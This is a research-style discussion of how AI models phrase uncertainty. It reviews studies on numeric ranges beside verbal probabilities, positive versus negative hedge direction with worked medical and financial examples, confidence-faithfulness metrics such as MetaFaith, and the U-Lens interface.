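Most proposals for improving hedges would make it clearer how probable something is, or make a model hedge only when it is unsure. Either approach could help users without changing whether a phrase points toward an outcome or away from it.

### Adding a number to the word

A model could write "it is unlikely (20% chance) that the deposit is refundable", so that readers don't have to guess the number. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, tested this format with 924 people, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, which use an official scale that gives each phrase a range of probabilities, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely". One group saw only the words. The others could open a table of the ranges,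 hover over the phrase to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it.

Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of what the report's writers meant. The researchers then calculated how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and someone reads it as 1–15%, the two ranges together cover 19 points and share 10, an overlap of about 53%.

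| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people who could open the table or hover over the phrase did so, and even they had overlaps of just 44% and 49%. Explaining a chatbot's vocabulary on a help page would probably not help most users much.

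Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that the overlap measure penalises precision. Someone who reads "even chance" as 45–55%, when the official range is 40–60%, gets an overlap of only 50%. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data with a measure that avoids this problem and found that the format made the same difference.

Brackets helped with all four phrases tested, but people disagreed more about the negative phrases than the positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

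These findings concern how people interpret a phrase, not what they do after reading it. People who saw a range in brackets could do well just by repeating it. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, recommended research on whether different formats lead to different decisions.

#### Is the word still needed?

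Mandel and Irwin also tested numbers without words. Their 1,202 participants read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or whether half would die. It gave the probability as a phrase, a phrase with a numerical range, or a range alone. Both formats with numbers conveyed the intended probability better than the phrase alone, and adding the phrase to the range brought no benefit.

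Adding a word to a number can make people's risk estimates less accurate. In a study by Knapp and colleagues that Mandel and Irwin review, people read about the risks of a cancer treatment. Some saw a word with a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others saw only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the word overestimated them far more. "Common" directs attention to the side effect occurring, so direction may have contributed, but the word also suggests a frequency well above 1 in 10.

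Jenkins and colleagues found that the order of the word and the number also matters: people understand "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)" differently. With the word first, people still tended to think of extreme outcomes, as they do after "unlikely" alone. This suggests that adding a number does more than correct people's estimate of the probability.

One possible explanation is that "unlikely" leans negative, while a percentage usually leans mildly positive because it names the outcome. Whichever half of the expression comes first may set the direction for the whole.

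Dropping "unlikely" would remove its strong negative lean but leave the mild positive lean of the number. A writer could reduce that too by giving numbers for both outcomes: "Of 100 deposits like yours, landlords return about 20 and keep about 80."

### Replacing "unlikely" with "a small probability"

Swapping the phrase is the only remedy that targets direction. The landslide and climate experiments support using a positive phrase for serious risks, since people who read one were more likely to evacuate and less likely to think of reasons why the event wouldn't happen. This helps the user only if acting is worthwhile.

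Suppose that acting costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* with probability *p*. A share *a*₊ of users act after a positive phrase, and a smaller share *a*₋ act after a negative one. Switching from the negative phrase to the positive one changes the average result per user by

(*a*₊ − *a*₋)(*pB* − *C*)

The first factor is the effect of direction. The second doesn't depend on the wording, and it determines whether the extra action helps or hurts.

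#### A medical example

Suppose a user describes a painful, swollen calf after a long flight, and a model estimates a 10% chance of a blood clot. If seeing a doctor costs $200 and catching a clot early is worth $20,000 to the user, the visit is worth 0.1 × $20,000 − $200 = $1,800 on average.

If 60% of users go after reading "there is a small probability that this is a blood clot", and 40% go after "this is unlikely to be a blood clot", the positive phrase is better by 0.2 × $1,800, or $360 per user. The main argument for wording serious risks positively is that a user who wrongly stays at home could lose far more than one who makes a needless visit.

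With these figures, a visit is worthwhile only if the chance of a clot is above 1%. A chatbot that pointed toward every remote danger would send many people to the doctor unnecessarily, and they might start to ignore its warnings.

#### A financial example

Another user asks about putting $1,000 into a start-up. The model estimates a 10% chance that the investment will pay back $5,000 and a 90% chance that the user will lose the $1,000. The average result is a loss of $500 (0.1 × $5,000 − $1,000).

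"There is a small probability that it will pay off" is accurate, but if it leads 20% more users to invest than "it is unlikely to pay off" does, users lose an average of $100 each. The probability and the effect of the phrase's direction are the same as in the medical example, but the negative phrase is better here.

The objection to using positive phrases as a general policy is that they may encourage people to act on weak answers. The medical user could face the same problem, because "It's possible that you've just strained a muscle" is also positive and may lead someone with a clot to stay home.

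A better rule might be to draw attention to the outcome the user would most regret ignoring. The medical answer would then mention the small probability of a clot, and the financial answer would say "you will probably lose the money".

Even this rule requires the model to know what is at stake for the user. If the medical user has no insurance and would pay $3,000 for the visit, the visit's average value falls from $1,800 to −$1,000, and a phrase that encourages it does harm by the same calculation. The model could instead state its advice openly: "The chance of a clot is about one in ten, and clots can be dangerous, so I'd see a doctor today." The user can then disagree with the advice without doubting the probability.

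### Stating both sides

A model could also give the probability and name both outcomes, as in "there is about a one in five chance that it works, so it probably will not". The reader then doesn't have to infer the other outcome. The landslide and climate experiments didn't test whether naming both outcomes weakens the effect of direction, because each phrase they compared named only one.

Paired wording may not remove the effect of positive or negative phrasing, because a two-part hedge seems to lean toward the half that comes last. For example, "it probably won't work, but there is about a one in five chance that it will" points toward success, while the reverse order points toward failure.

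In Jenkins and colleagues' test, by contrast, the first half seemed to matter more. The difference may arise because "so" and "but" mark the second half as the conclusion, while brackets mark it as an aside. Joining the halves with "and" may be more neutral, as in "It works for about one patient in five and fails for the other four."

To test this, researchers could show one group the two-sided sentence, a second group the same sentence in reverse order, a third only the positive phrase, and a fourth only the negative phrase. If decisions differed less between the two orders than between the two one-sided phrases, two-sided wording would be a partial remedy. Unlike choosing a single phrase, using it wouldn't require information about the user's stakes.

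### Matching hedges to the model's confidence

Some researchers have tried to make models hedge only as much as their own confidence warrants. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested how well 16 models did this on ten sets of questions. Their measure works as follows:

1. Split the model's answer into separate claims.
2. Have a second model, the judge, rate how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1.
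3. Estimate the first model's confidence in each claim from 20 repeated answers, as in Liu and Cohan's tests.
4. Compare the two numbers for each claim.

The score for an answer with *N* claims is

*F* = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|

Here dec(*A*) is the judge's rating for claim *A* and conf(*A*) is the model's confidence in it. If a model is 40% confident in its only claim and the judge rates the wording 0.9, *F* is 0.5. The researchers average the scores so that low and high confidence count equally. A model whose wording was unrelated to its confidence would score about 0.5.

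Without an instruction to hedge, the models scored about 0.5 or less, because they stated nearly everything decisively. A simple instruction to hedge when uncertain raised scores by up to 0.2. MetaFaith adds a longer prompt, written by another model, which describes the answering model as highly aware of its own confidence and gives it examples of hedges. On questions about people and works, many of them obscure, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction and 0.75 with the longer prompt. Human annotators preferred the MetaFaith answers 83% of the time.

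When the researchers removed the language about self-awareness, GPT-4o-mini still scored about 0.69, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from the rest of the prompt, including its examples of hedges. A model may well copy whether those examples are positive or negative, so a prompt that makes hedges match confidence better could also make them more positive or more negative.

#### Why the score misses direction

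Suppose a model is 40% confident that a deposit is refundable, and the judge rates both "it is possible that the deposit is refundable" and "it is uncertain that the deposit is refundable" at 0.45. Either sentence gets

1 − |0.45 − 0.40| = 0.95

The result hardly changes if the judge uses the averages from Duan and colleagues' table of human judgments, which are 46% for "possible" and 36% for "uncertain". The scores are then 0.94 and 0.96. A model could score equally well using only positive phrases or only negative ones, although the two might lead the tenant to different decisions.

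Negative phrases may also lead the judge to give wrong ratings. Its instructions include the example "There's little chance that anyone other than" a named novelist directed a certain film, with a rating of 0.129. The low rating fits the words "little chance", but a reader would conclude that the novelist very likely directed the film.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the deposit is *not* refundable and writes "there is little chance that the deposit is refundable". Suppose also that the judge gives this 0.13. If the claim is recorded as "the deposit is refundable", in which the model has 10% confidence, the score is 0.97. If it is recorded as "the deposit is not refundable", the score is 0.23. Training a model on such scores could teach it to avoid negative phrases just because the scoring handles them badly.

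Liu and colleagues also compared four small models' hedges with the percentages the models gave when asked for their confidence. The two matched at chance level or worse. Adding a model's own percentage to its hedge could therefore produce contradictory answers, such as "almost certainly (40%)".

#### Training with metacognitive feedback

A later study with the same lead author trains models instead of prompting them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a model first learns to put a confidence number after each sentence. The main part of its reward is

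*r* = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − (*c* − *g*)²]

Here *N* is the number of sentences, *c* is the number the model writes, and *g* is its confidence as estimated from repeated answers. If *g* is 0.4 for a sentence, the model gets 0.99 for writing 0.3 and 0.75 for writing 0.9. The model also gets smaller rewards for correct answers, numbers that match accuracy, and the right format.

"Metacognitive" refers to judging one's own performance. During training, the model also predicts how well its numbers match its confidence, and the researchers calculate

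*Z* = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

When an answer's numbers match the model's confidence better than average, the training multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*. This factor can reach 2 if the model's assessment of the match is also accurate.

In a second stage, another model rewrites each sentence, replacing the number with a hedge from a list for that level of confidence. On a refined version of the MetaFaith score, averaged over ten sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with numbers and scored 0.82 with hedges. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the self-judgments, reached 0.77. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer the newest models, scored 0.61 and 0.70 with a metacognitive prompt.

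A model can score high even when its answers are wrong. By this measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is "confident" and should state that answer plainly. The trained Llama model got only 41% of its answers right, up from 31%.

The first stage involves only numbers, so it can't affect whether a hedge is positive or negative. That is determined during the rewriting, when a confidence of 0.3 could become "possibly" or "it is doubtful that". The instructions to the rewriting model call for suitable, varied hedges that preserve the content but don't specify their direction, so the direction depends on the list and the model's tendencies.

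This separation could be useful because a developer can change the list without repeating the training. For each level of confidence, the list could include a positive and a negative phrase that people have already confirmed convey the same probability. These pairs would supply the matched answers needed for a direct test on users.

### Showing which parts of an answer are uncertain

In a long answer, users may not know which of many claims to check. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read biographies and explanations of events and scientific topics, all written by a language model. The participants doubted single words, whole sentences, longer passages and connections between statements. One participant noticed that a text described an observation in 1054 but later gave 1968 as the date of first detection. A hedge on either sentence alone might not alert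 users to that kind of problem.

The U-Lens interface groups uncertain content into items to inspect and ranks them by priority. For each item, it gives information to help the user judge the problem and suggests what to do. In an answer about a rental contract, such an interface might mark the sentence about the deposit, note that two clauses in the contract conflict, and suggest asking the landlord which one applies.

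Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people, who each used both U-Lens and an interface that only showed confidence cues. The participants had to verify long answers but could check only a limited amount. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. They also felt it helped them more to understand the uncertainty, judge it and decide what to do.

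The comparison interface also showed uncertainty, so the improvement must come from something else in U-Lens, such as the priorities, the explanations or the suggested actions. The test can't separate the effects of these features, and with 18 people it gives only a rough estimate of the benefits.

U-Lens doesn't control the direction of hedges, but it may make direction less important, because a tenant who can see the conflicting clauses has more information than the word "doubtful" provides. However, the explanations themselves can be phrased positively ("this clause may allow a refund") or negatively ("it is unclear that this clause allows a refund"). Marking a sentence as uncertain may also act like a negative phrase. Researchers could check this by running the sentence-completion test with and without the mark.
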